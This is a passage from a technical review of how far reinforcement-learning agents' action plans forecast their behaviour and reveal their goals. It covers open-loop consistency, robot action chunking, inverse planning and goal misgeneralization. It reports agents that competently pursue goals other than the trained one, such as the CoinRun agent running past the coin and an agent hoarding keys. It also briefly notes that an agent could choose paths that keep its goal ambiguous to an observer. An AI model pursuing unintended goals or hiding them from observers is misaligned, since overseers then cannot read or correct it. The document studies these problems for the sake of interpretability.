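A network that makes this mistake and overvalues "go, left" will output that plan. If the agent then replans at the junction, it will turn left in half of all runs, so the plan correctly forecasts its behaviour half the time. The correctly valued plan, "go, wait", never does. The error in value improves the forecast here because a log of a reacting agent records actions that such an agent takes. Nearly all the theory concerns how well a plan would score if carried out, which is a separate question from how well it predicts behaviour.

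### Open-loop consistency

Li, Park and Levine measure how much a log depends on the agent's reactions by comparing two collections of runs from the same starting state. The first is the log itself. The second is what would result from replaying the log's action sequences, in the same proportions, without observing what happens along the way. If the logged agent never reacted to anything, the two collections have the same statistics.

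They measure the difference by total variation distance, $D_{TV}$, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Let $P$ describe the log and $P^{\circ}$ the blind replay. For sequences of $h$ actions, the log is weakly $\varepsilon_h$-open-loop consistent if, for every starting state in it,

$$D_{TV}\big(P^{\circ}(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k} \mid s_t),\; P(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k} \mid s_t)\big) \le \varepsilon_h \qquad k = 1, \ldots, h-1$$

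and the same limit holds for the state $s_{t+h}$ at the end of the sequence. In the junction log, "green, left" and "red, right" each make up half of the runs. In the blind replay, all four combinations of light and turn make up a quarter. The distance is 0.5, which is very large.

Strong consistency adds a condition on each logged sequence separately:

$$D_{TV}\big(T(s_{t+k} \mid s_t, a_t, \ldots, a_{t+k-1}),\; P(s_{t+k} \mid s_t, a_t, \ldots, a_{t+h-1})\big) \le \varepsilon_h \qquad k = 1, \ldots, h$$

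Here $T$ is the probability that the agent reaches a state if it takes the actions without observing the states in between, and $P$ is how often that state occurs among the logged runs that contain the whole action sequence.

The two conditions can give very different results. Suppose 98 per cent of the logged runs come from an agent that always waits at the junction and only 2 per cent from the reacting agent. The overall distance between log and replay falls to 0.01, so the log is weakly consistent to a high degree. But the light was green in all of the few logged runs with "go, left", whereas it is green only half the time when that sequence is played blind. The distance for that sequence is therefore still 0.5. A learner that picks the sequence with the highest average will pick "go, left" over waiting, because the rarity of a sequence doesn't affect its average.

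Li, Park and Levine prove that this danger is general. Even if a log is very nearly consistent in the weak sense and contains the best action sequences, an agent that learns from it and executes its sequences without reacting to new observations can lose almost half of the highest possible return. They explain that the value network cannot distinguish a lucky success from one that a reacting agent could achieve reliably. Strong consistency limits the loss to an amount that shrinks with $\varepsilon_h$, however poor the logged behaviour was.

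### Numbers in the bound

Their most basic result concerns an agent that simply copies the logged sequences. Let $\hat V$ be the value that a learner would calculate for this agent from the log, and $V$ the value it would actually get by playing the sequences blind. If the log is weakly consistent and every reward lies between 0 and 1, then

$$\big|V - \hat V\big| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\, \varepsilon_h}{(1-\gamma)\,\big(1-(1-\varepsilon_h)\,\gamma^h\big)}$$

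With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. For chunks of ten actions, $\gamma^{h}$ is about 0.904, and the bound works out as follows:

| Inconsistency $\varepsilon_h$ | Largest possible error in value, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 |
| 0.1 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 90 |

When the inconsistency $\varepsilon_h$ is small, each percentage point of it can add about ten points of error in value. The error can grow this large because the learner estimates the value of one chunk partly from its estimate for the next, and each estimate may be wrong in the same direction. The bound can't be tightened without further assumptions, because for any $\varepsilon_h$ up to 0.5, the error equals the bound in some environments.

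These figures are about value, and a plan can be an excellent forecast of behaviour even when the bound on value error is large. Suppose each step goes exactly as expected with probability 0.999, and otherwise anything may happen. Li, Park and Levine show that any log from such a world is weakly consistent with $\varepsilon_h = 3(1 - 0.999^{9})$, or about 0.027, for ten-action chunks. The bound then allows an error of about 22 points out of 100. Yet in 99 per cent of cases nothing unexpected happens during the nine transitions between the first action and the last, so the agent has no new information that would make it depart from its plan.

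Perfect consistency doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. Suppose an agent ignores the light at the junction and tosses a coin to decide whether to turn left or right. Its actions don't depend on what it sees, so blind replay has the same statistics as the log and $\varepsilon_h$ is zero. But if the agent writes "go, left" on the way to the junction and tosses again when it arrives, its plan will be wrong half the time. Consistency compares frequencies over many runs, so it doesn't measure how well a single plan predicts the run that follows it, which is what a reader wants to know.

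*DREAM-Chunk* (2026), which studies robots that output chunks of actions, uses a measure closer to the reader's question. It compares the action a robot executes partway through a chunk with the first action of a new chunk generated from the latest observation. The robot counts as reactive if the two agree, even if the executed action came from an old plan. Measuring this agreement for every later action in a plan would show how far ahead the plan can be trusted if the agent is free to replan. *DREAM-Chunk* also notes that random disturbances move the robot off the path its original chunk assumed, so the chunk's later actions no longer match what the policy would now choose.

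### When only the first action is sound

Li, Park and Levine also ask when an agent that executes only the first action of each plan does nearly as well as the best possible agent. Strong consistency gives only a weak guarantee of this. With a discount factor of 0.99 and chunks of ten actions, the guarantee is informative only if $\varepsilon_h$ is below about 0.0003.

They get a more useful guarantee from different conditions. The log has to be a mixture of sources, one of which is an optimal agent. Within each source, once we know the state and the first action, the outcome may vary by at most $\vartheta^L$. Across the whole log, once we know the state and the entire sequence, the outcome may vary by at most $\vartheta^G$. By outcome they mean the rewards during the chunk plus the best return available afterwards. The agent that executes only first actions then falls short of the optimum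 by at most

$$\frac{\vartheta^L}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\vartheta^G + \gamma^h \min(\vartheta^L, \vartheta^G)}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^h)}$$

The junction log meets these conditions exactly. After every "go", the reacting agent earned 1 and the waiting agent earned 0.6, and each full sequence always earned the same amount. Both quantities are zero, so the shortfall is zero. An agent that wrongly values "go, left" at 1 will go, look at the light, plan again and collect the maximum. If it followed the same plan without looking at the light, it would get half as much. Li, Park and Levine prove more generally that there are cases where executing only the first action of each chunk gives near-perfect results and executing whole chunks gives very poor ones.

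A new observation doesn't always help. Suppose the log comes from an agent that buys lottery tickets and collects the prize when it wins. The sequence "buy, collect" then appears only in winning runs, so it seems very valuable. An agent that learns from this log will buy a ticket, and by the time it can observe that it has lost, it has already spent the money. The guarantee doesn't apply because the outcome after "buy" varies enormously. Li, Park and Levine call such unlikely paths to unusually high returns stochastic shortcuts, and they prove a further guarantee for environments without them, given a condition on how the log was put together.

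These results establish that the first action in a plan is good, but they establish nothing about the later actions, which are the only ones that count as forecasts. At the junction, the agent performs perfectly even though the second half of its plan is right no more than half the time.

### How much of the plan an agent carries out

The simplest way to make a plan reliable is to have the agent carry it out. Designs differ a great deal in how much of each plan they use, and in what shapes the part after the first action:

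| Method | How much of each plan the agent carries out | What shapes the later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Attentive Writer (2016) | A stretch whose length the agent learns | Reward |
| Policy horizon regression (2021) | All of it: 4, 8 or 16 actions | Copying a teacher that reacts at every step |
| Generative Planning Method (2022) | Until a sufficiently better plan comes along | Estimated value of sequences |
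| Action-chunking and diffusion policies in robotics (since 2023) | Usually an opening part, up to about a second | Copying demonstrations |
| Sequence Reinforcement Learning (2025) | All of it: 2 to 16 actions | Value of each action in a predicted state |
| Q-chunking (2025) | All of it | Estimated value, kept close to logged behaviour |
| Decoupled Q-chunking (2025) | Usually all of a short output of 1 or 5 actions | Value of the best longer sequence |

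The Strategic Attentive Writer, by Vezhnevets and colleagues, is an early example of an agent that learns how long to follow its plan before revising it. Anyone reading its plans would need to see that length as well as the actions.

Policy horizon regression comes closest to training a plan as a forecast. In *Learning to Plan via a Multi-Step Policy Regression Method*, Wagner, Janschek and colleagues (2021) first train a teacher that picks one action at a time. They then train a student on the teacher's successful runs to predict, from a single observation, the teacher's action at that step and each following step. For each step, the student outputs a probability for every possible action.

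At the junction, a student trained in this way would give left and right a probability of one half each and waiting a probability of zero. These probabilities match the reacting teacher's behaviour and show how uncertain the second step is. But the student has to carry out its sequence without new observations, so it turns the wrong way half the time. It also predicts each step separately, so if the teacher always made two left turns or two right turns, the student's output would still allow a left followed by a right, which the teacher never does.

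Training only on successful runs creates a further bias. In the lottery example, a student trained only on the teacher's wins would predict a win every time. Wagner and colleagues say that their method needs tasks that are "not highly stochastic", and they tested it on two grid mazes and the video game Pong. In one maze, the position of an opening changed between episodes, but the agent could see it from the start, so it learned nothing new about the position partway through a plan. The students played as well as the teacher and took at most half the time to run. On one route through that maze, a student that planned four actions at a time turned towards the opening at its fourth and eighth actions, so the later parts of its plans contained real decisions.

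Instead of scoring logged sequences directly, Sequence Reinforcement Learning (Patel and Siegelmann, 2025, *Overcoming Slow Decision Frequencies in Continuous Control*) trains a model of the environment alongside the agent. During training, the agent proposes a sequence of actions, the model predicts the state after each one, and a value network scores each action in its predicted state. This way, lucky circumstances in the log can't raise a sequence's score. But the model learns to minimise the average squared error of its predictions. At the junction, the prediction that does this is a light halfway between green and red, so the value network would have to score a turn under a light that never occurs.

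Patel and Siegelmann also tested the Generative Planning Method on four simulated control tasks. They trained the agent with the method's usual plans of three actions, then had it carry out sequences of various lengths without new observations. It did best with sequences of one action. This seems to conflict with the steady performance that Zhang and colleagues found when their agent carried out whole plans, but that agent was built to run each plan to its end. Patel and Siegelmann also used sequences much longer than three actions, and they acknowledge that short plans may not generalise to longer ones.

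The result suggests that on these tasks a new observation changes the agent's action enough to affect the outcome. It is weaker evidence of how different the actions would look to a person. In a balancing task, a very small correction can determine whether the agent stays up, so a plan could be almost right at every step and still end in a fall.

Patel and Siegelmann suggest that long action sequences could make a policy easier to explain and let people override it early for safety. By their own figures, early override would be difficult in some tasks. They put human reaction time at 150 milliseconds or more, but the simulated two-legged walker acts every 8 milliseconds, so it would finish a sequence of 16 actions in 128 milliseconds, before a person could react. A simulated four-legged robot that acts every 50 milliseconds would take 0.8 seconds to complete the same number of actions.

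### Why robots keep to their chunks

In robotics, agents mostly learn chunks of actions by imitating people, and researchers found that executing a substantial part of each chunk worked better than replanning at every step. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trace this practice to two methods, Action Chunking with Transformers and Diffusion Policy, and ask why it helps, since a robot that observes its surroundings more often should be able to correct more errors.

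Their answer is that human demonstrators remember things that the robot doesn't. Many robot policies see only the latest one or two camera frames. A demonstrator might pause for a second before inserting a gear. A robot copying the pause can't tell from two frames how long it has been still, and if it replans at every step it may never move. A chunk of actions that includes the end of the pause gets it moving again. Similarly, if demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left in some runs and on the right in others, a robot that replans at every step may keep changing sides.

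Zeng and colleagues trained policies that always predicted 15 actions and varied how many the robot executed before replanning, from 1 to 15. When the demonstrations came from a program whose actions depended only on the present state, replanning after every action worked best or nearly best. When the demonstrator's actions also depended on the past, executing more actions before replanning helped. Giving the policy a long enough memory removed this benefit, and the robots that replanned most often then did best.

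If a robot has a short memory, only its plan records which side it has chosen to pass on. This resembles Bratman's second reason for having intentions, which is to coordinate with one's later self. If the robot discards the plan, its next plan may take the other side even though nothing in the world has changed, so a reader needs to know how many of the displayed actions the robot will execute. A robot with a longer memory could replan constantly and still stay consistent with its earlier plans, because its record of recent movement shows which side it has started to pass on.

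### Shorter outputs, and some longer ones

Zeng and colleagues stress that they object only to executing long sequences without new observations, not to predicting them. In principle, a robot could display 15 actions and execute one. But there is little reason to have an agent produce a plan it will mostly discard, and long sequences are hard to learn. Decoupled Q-chunking therefore separates the sequence that the value network evaluates from the one that the policy outputs.

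The main value network scores sequences of, say, 25 actions. A second value network learns what a short opening is worth if the best continuation follows it:

$$Q^{P}(s, \text{opening}) \;\approx\; \max_{\text{rest}}\; Q(s, [\text{opening}, \text{rest}])$$

The policy then only has to find a good opening of one or five actions. The second network learns the value of the best continuation, so no part of the system has to output that continuation. At the junction, an agent that outputs one action would produce only "go", which is a correct forecast with almost no content.

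The approach works well. Li, Park and Levine tested it on six hard simulated tasks, in which a robot arm rearranges cubes or solves a button puzzle, or a humanoid robot finds its way through a maze. These are the success rates in per cent when the value network scored 25 actions, with Q-chunking in the first column and the new method in the other two:

| Task | Policy outputs 25 actions | Policy outputs 5 | Policy outputs 1 |
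|---|---|---|---|
| Three cubes | 21 | 98 | 76 |
| Four cubes | 12 | 92 | 45 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 34 | 10 |
| Humanoid maze | 0 | 51 | 92 |
| Puzzle, 4 × 5 buttons | 30 | 96 | 91 |
| Puzzle, 4 × 6 buttons | 37 | 68 | 83 |

The longest outputs did worst on every task, partly because they are difficult to learn. Outputs of five actions did better than single actions on four of the six tasks, so the most reactive policy isn't always the best. But five actions are still very few compared with an episode that can last a thousand steps or more.

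Li, Park and Levine took Q-chunking policies that output five actions at a time and had the agent execute only the first before observing again and choosing another five. This isolates the effect of the new observations. Success rose from 48 to 80 per cent in the humanoid maze and changed by at most five percentage points on the other five tasks. In the maze, therefore, the four later actions must often have differed from those the agent would have chosen after a new observation. The similar scores on the other tasks don't prove that the actions agreed, because different actions can succeed equally often.

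*Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that choosing one action at a time can be worse than committing to a longer sequence, even when computation is not a constraint. If a policy is partly random, each new sample may interrupt what the agent was doing, so it can be better to continue in states where little is likely to change. The method chooses a sequence length for each state, so a reader would get longer plans in those states and shorter ones where things change quickly.

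Computing time is another reason for longer chunks. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, are often too slow to run at every control step. According to *Coupling Execution Horizon and Sampling Depth in Flow-Matching VLA Policies* (2026), a robot that executes 20 actions at a time can also generate them with a coarser calculation, which makes inference up to 5.6 times faster. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) adds that frequent replanning produces more frequent jumps between independently generated chunks.

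But longer chunks help only up to a point. On CALVIN, a benchmark where a robot must complete several instructions in a row, *GaussVLA* (2026) reports an average of 1.47 completed tasks with chunks of 10 actions and 1.65 with chunks of 20. Results fell on every measure with chunks of 50, and the paper keeps 10 as its default so that the robot can replan often. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) derives an intermediate best execution length. This length is longer when jumps between chunks do more harm, and shorter when the policy predicts the effects of its actions poorly.

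*PACE* (2026) keeps the length of the predicted chunk fixed and calculates from the chunk how many of its actions to execute, so the number can differ between smooth movement through free space and a moment of contact. The calculation follows a deterministic rule, so anyone with the chunk and the rule could work out in advance which actions the robot would carry out before its next observation.

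## What theory says about plans as evidence of goals

Someone who could perfectly forecast an agent's next twenty actions would still have to work out what the actions are for. A planner works from a goal to a sequence of actions, while an observer has to infer the goal from the actions. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009) formalize this inference in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*. They assume that agents choose actions that serve their goals fairly efficiently, given their beliefs about the world. An observer who makes the same assumption can estimate, for each possible goal, how likely an agent with that goal would be to act this way.

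Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, turns the answers into probabilities. For a plan $\tau$ and a goal $G$,

$$P(G \mid \tau) = \frac{P(\tau \mid G)\,P(G)}{\sum_{G'} P(\tau \mid G')\,P(G')}$$

The prior, $P(G)$, is how probable the goal was before the observer saw the plan. The likelihood, $P(\tau \mid G)$, is how probable the plan would be if the agent had that goal. To calculate it, Baker and colleagues assume that the agent usually picks good actions but sometimes picks worse ones:

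$$P(a \mid s, G) \propto e^{\beta\, Q_G(s,a)}$$

Here $Q_G(s,a)$ is minus the expected cost of reaching $G$ if the agent starts with action $a$. The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent chooses good actions. When $\beta$ is zero, the agent acts at random, and when $\beta$ is very high, it almost always takes the best action. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the likelihood of the whole sequence. A goal therefore becomes more probable when the plan is an efficient way to reach it and an inefficient way to reach the others.

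### A corridor with two goals

Suppose an agent stands at the foot of a T-shaped corridor, five steps from the junction. One possible goal is at the left end of the crossbar and the other is at the right end. The two goals are equally probable at first, and each step carries a penalty of 1.

If the agent's plan consists of the five steps to the junction, the observer learns nothing about its goal, because an agent with either goal would have to take them. The odds stay at 1 to 1. If the plan continues with two steps to the left, an agent that wanted the right-hand goal would have to walk those two steps back, adding four steps to its route. With $\beta = 1$, the plan is $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely if the agent wants the left-hand goal, and the odds rise to about 55 to 1.

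| Steps in the plan | Extra steps if the agent wants the right-hand goal | Odds for the left-hand goal, β = 1 | Odds, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 55 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 8 | 6 | 403 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |

A plan is evidence about which of two goals an agent has only if it extends past the point where the routes to them diverge. If the routes shared their first fifty steps, a fifty-step plan would still leave the odds at 1 to 1. Zhang and colleagues' driving agent plans one second ahead, so its plans can't show which of two destinations along the same road it is heading for until the car is close to the turn where the routes diverge.

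Reading an agent's plans can reveal its goal earlier than watching it act. If an agent outputs one action at a time, an observer has to wait until it has taken all seven steps for the odds to reach 55 to 1, whereas a seven-step plan provides the same evidence before the agent moves. With five-step plans, the observer learns nothing at the start but sees as far as the seventh step once the agent has taken two steps and planned again.

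But this treats planned steps as equivalent to steps the agent has taken, which isn't quite right. A step in the wrong direction delays the agent only if the agent takes it, so an agent that replans can include a wrong turn late in its plan without ever being delayed by it. The Generative Planning Method's training also had the least influence on those late steps. An observer could allow for this by using a lower $\beta$ for steps the agent may never take, and the last column of the table shows how much difference that can make.

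The route may also depend on who is watching. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, by Persiani and Hellström, describes how to generate plans that help an observer tell the agent's goal from other candidates. An agent could instead choose a path that keeps its goal ambiguous for as long as possible.

### Necessary steps and missing goals

Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, calculate the likelihood in a different way, which lets ordinary planning software do most of the work. For each possible goal, the software finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions $O$ and the cheapest plan that does not. Their formula then amounts to

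$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta \Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = \text{cost with } O - \text{cost without } O$$

In the corridor, an agent must take the seven steps to reach the left-hand goal, so their likelihood is 1 for that goal. For the right-hand goal, $\Delta$ is 4 and the likelihood is about 1 in 55.6, so the odds are nearly the same as before.

The formula gives a different result on an open floor. Suppose the agent can move only forwards, backwards and sideways, and that one goal is straight ahead, another ahead to the left and a third ahead to the right. A first step forwards is on a shortest route to all three. An agent heading for either side goal could equally well start with a sideways step, but one heading straight ahead would then need two extra steps. With $\beta = 1$, the step forwards has a likelihood of 0.88 for the goal straight ahead and 0.5 for each of the others. A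 step that is on a shortest route to every goal can therefore still be evidence for one of them, if all shortest routes to that goal start with it.

Ramírez and Geffner tested their method on six kinds of problem, with 15 problems for each setting. In one kind, a hidden agent stacked six lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, and the method was given a sample of the agent's actions. With a planner that finds optimal plans, the method always ranked the right word first or tied for first. But with 10 per cent of the actions, an average of six words shared first place. The average fell to 2.2 with half of the actions and 1.1 with all of them. In a kitchen problem with only three possible goals, an average of about 1.5 still shared first place when the method was given every action. The method can thus rank the right goal among the most likely long before there is enough evidence to identify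 it.

Early evidence can also favour the wrong goals. In one paper's main illustration, an agent crosses a grid with six possible goals, labelled A to F, on a path that isn't the shortest way to any of them. Until the third step, A, B and C look most likely. After the seventh, C and D do. E, where the agent ends up, doesn't stand out until after the eleventh.

These calculations assume that each action has a predictable result, that the observer knows where the agent started, and that the observer's list of possible goals includes the true one. The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Baker and colleagues describe a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind or finished an errand, such as posting a letter, but an observer whose list contains only fixed destinations has to treat her behaviour as erratic.

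Allowing for an errand can also change the odds greatly in the corridor example. Suppose the agent might have either of the two original goals, or might want to collect something from the left arm and then go to the right-hand goal, and that this errand is a tenth as probable as either original goal. The two steps to the left fit the errand perfectly, so the odds that the agent will finish on the left are about 8 to 1 instead of 55 to 1, even though the plan and the agent's rationality are the same.

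Baker and colleagues allow for subgoals and for goals that change, and say that the method needs strong priors over goals. They compared versions of the model with people's judgements about animated figures moving through mazes, and found evidence that people make approximately this kind of rational inference. In such a maze, people can see the objects that the figure might be heading for, but nobody has a comparable list of possible goals for a neural network trained on camera images.

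### Many rewards, one behaviour

A reinforcement-learning agent's possible goals include more than places to reach, because a reward function can assign any number to any event. An observer who wants to explain the agent's behaviour by a reward function therefore has infinitely many to choose from. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from the behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and they called the size of this set a key issue.

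A reward function $R$ makes a policy $\pi$ optimal if the agent could never gain by choosing a different action:

$$Q^{\pi}_R(s, \pi(s)) \;\ge\; Q^{\pi}_R(s, a) \qquad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

Here $Q^{\pi}_R$ is the value function for $\pi$ under the reward function $R$. If $R$ is zero everywhere, both sides are zero, so every policy is optimal. If two reward functions both satisfy the condition, so does any mixture of them, because the returns add up. A car that turns into the side road may do so because of the depot, the quiet street, or any mixture of the two.

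Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward function under which the observed policy does much better than other policies. This rules out the zero reward, and computers can solve the resulting problem efficiently. But the method only chooses among reward functions that explain the policy equally well, so the choice adds no evidence about the agent.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask what would remain uncertain even with unlimited data. They consider environments with finitely many states and actions, and describe a source of data as a function $f$ that turns a reward function into observations. An observer can't distinguish $R_1$ from $R_2$ if $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$. Whether this matters depends on what the observer wants to know. If that is some other quantity $g$, the ambiguity is harmless as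 long as

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

Some differences between reward functions never matter for predicting an optimal agent. One reward function may differ from another by potential shaping, which means that

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\Phi$ gives each state a number. Suppose $\Phi$ is 5 at the bakery on the car's route and 0 everywhere else. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the car gains an extra 4.95 on arriving at the bakery and loses 5 on leaving at the next step. Seen from the moment of arrival, the later loss is worth $0.99 \times 5 = 4.95$, so the two cancel. Anyone who read the reward function might think that the bakery attracts the car, but the best way to drive is the same as without these payments. That holds in every environment, so no experiment on an optimal agent's behaviour could reveal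 the difference.

Other differences between reward functions are harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose an agent parking a car is equally likely to find a shaded or a sunny space in a car park. One reward function pays 1 for either space, and another pays 2 for shade and nothing for sun, so entering the car park is worth 1 on average under both. If somebody then builds a roof over the whole car park, entering is worth 2 under the second function but still 1 under the first, and an agent with the second might drive further to get there. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change to a reward function redistribution. It also allows any reward for events that are impossible in the present environment, so an agent's behaviour in that environment gives no information about what it would do if those events became possible.

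They also prove that anything an observer could calculate from a source of data leaves the reward at least as ambiguous as the source does. When an agent outputs a plan, its policy determines that plan, so someone who reads the plan can't learn more about the reward than someone who has the whole policy, and even the whole policy is consistent with many reward functions.

Watching the agent in several environments narrows the set of goals that could explain its plans. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier studies that reduced the ambiguity by combining behaviour from several tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept that a wide enough range of environments would leave only harmless ambiguity, such as the units of reward, if the agent behaved optimally in all of them. Their own argument, however, concerns agents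 that make mistakes.

### Goals and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's biases and errors. They then suppose that the observer already knows the environment and the agent's complete policy $\pi$, so that further watching would be pointless, and ask which pairs satisfy

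$$p(R) = \pi$$

Their theorem is that, for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner that outputs $\pi$ regardless of the reward meets this condition. So if we assume nothing about how well the agent plans, we can't use its behaviour to rule out any goal. The car that drives to the depot may have the goal of getting there and plan well, or it may have the goal of staying away and plan as badly as possible.

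Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help us reject the second one, absurd as it is. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By that measure, the second explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, since it only adds a minus sign to the reward and another to the planner. Some other useless explanations are close to the shortest possible. In one, the agent has no goal and just follows $\pi$. In another, it earns a point whenever it does what $\pi$ would do, and looks only one step ahead. The proof requires a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, which is a mild condition.

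They also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than these useless ones. Their arguments for this are about humans. An account of someone's irrationality would have to specify, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate and, separately, for wine. The same may not hold for a reinforcement-learning agent, because engineers wrote its learning algorithm and know its training reward.

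Armstrong and Mindermann propose to resolve this by adding "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, which observation alone can't supply. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what somebody else wants and where that person went wrong. An observer who sets the rationality parameter $\beta$ to 1, for example, assumes that the agent tends to move towards its goal. A negative $\beta$ would reverse the odds in the corridor.

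It seems reasonable to assume that a trained agent is good at earning the training reward in situations like those it trained on. This rules out a car that is trying to avoid the depot and failing every time. So the theorem shouldn't worry a passenger very much, but the assumption still allows any goal that would have earned about the same reward during training.

### Goals that agree in training

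In the training levels of the video game CoinRun, the coin was at the right-hand end, so an agent that ran there could have been pursuing either the coin or the end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, with 10 points for the coin and none for anything else. When they put the coin in a random reachable place in the test levels, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it ran past the coin to the end of the level.

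Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, which occurs when an agent in a new environment still acts competently but appears to pursue a different reward from the one it trained on, and scores badly as a result. In the training levels, as in the stem of the corridor, both goals lead to the same plans, so even a complete plan for each of the 100,000 levels would have left the odds between the two goals at 1 to 1.

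Their formal definition uses inverse planning. It compares how well two kinds of explanation fit a system's path, one in which the system is an agent pursuing some reward and one in which it is a device that reacts in fixed ways. They tried this on a small grid, with paths they generated by simple rules. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced the paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a familiar route. So the method can tell competent pursuit of a wrong goal from a loss of competence, but only after the researchers have specified which goals and devices are possible and how probable each is. They acknowledge that this is generally hard, and that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

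Varied training can make an agent more likely to learn the intended goal. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably in the test. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. But in Langosco and colleagues' maze experiment, where a mouse had to find cheese, the agent kept heading for the upper right corner until the cheese was placed across quite a large region during training. So there is no general rule for how much variety is enough.

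An agent can collect the coin in most test levels without pursuing it. The follow-up paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, while a baseline agent, used to measure how often an agent would pick up the coin in passing, collected it in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests that the 3.63-point difference may come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. It also describes an agent that kept learning in the test levels and did go on to pursue the coin, so new experience can change which goal an agent pursues even without any information about rewards in the new setting.

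Even when an agent heads straight for an object, its path doesn't show which property of the object matters. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line was in its way. A plan displayed during training would have led to the yellow line, and a reader could have described the goal as "the line" or "the yellow thing" without being able to tell that the two descriptions would later predict different choices.

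In another of their mazes, the agent used keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers tested it with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless. During training, a plan that led to a key would have looked like a sensible way to get a chest open. The later behaviour suggests that the agent had come to pursue keys whether or not they helped it do so.

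Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also applies to the CoinRun agent, which may have had the coin as its goal but failed to recognise it in an unfamiliar place. In that case, running past it was a mistake. Langosco and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. Their agent had an actor, which chose the actions, and a critic, which estimated the value of each state. They compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. If the critic had assigned value to the coin but failed to recognise it in new places, removing it from its usual place should have lowered the estimate.

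The actor pursued yet another goal. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the critic still gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there. The actor went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it got that far. The Generative Planning Method similarly uses one network to generate plans and another to score them, so its plans and scores could also point to different goals. The scores wouldn't necessarily reveal the agent's goal either, since each is a single number that doesn't show which future outcome it depends on.

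## Agents that record the outcomes they expect

Suppose a car plans to turn left and its value function gives the plan a score of 8. A passenger who can see the plan and the score still doesn't know what the agent expects the turn to lead to. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) try to supply this information. Their agents choose one action at a time and output no plans, but they also record the future states on which each value is based. Yau and colleagues call this record a belief map and present it as a description of the outcome the agent intends.

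### What a value leaves out

Yau and colleagues first argue that the agent has to build the record during training, because nobody can reconstruct it from the finished values. In their example, an agent moves up or down twice, and the episode ends. The first move earns nothing. The second earns 2 if it repeats the first and 1 if it changes direction. Without discounting, the starting state is worth 2, but someone who knows only that number can't tell whether the agent will go up twice or down twice. They conclude that, in any environment with more than one optimal policy, no post-hoc explanation can recover the future the agent expects.

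Even when two options have different values, those values may not show which rewards the agent expects or when. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the values are 3.26 and 3.52. These are close, although the first route gives all its reward at the end and the second gives a little at each step. The individual expected rewards can't be recovered from their sum.

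The proof therefore rules out methods that use only values, such as predicting an agent's behaviour from that of earlier agents with similar values. But Yau and colleagues' conclusion is broader than their proof. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes the usual sense of a post-hoc explanation, which is one that comes after the agent has finished learning. A researcher can still run the agent then and see which way it goes, or look for a plan in the internal activity of its network. Even the full table of values would help in the example, since a researcher could use it to predict that an agent that has gone up will go up again, though not which way the agent will move first.

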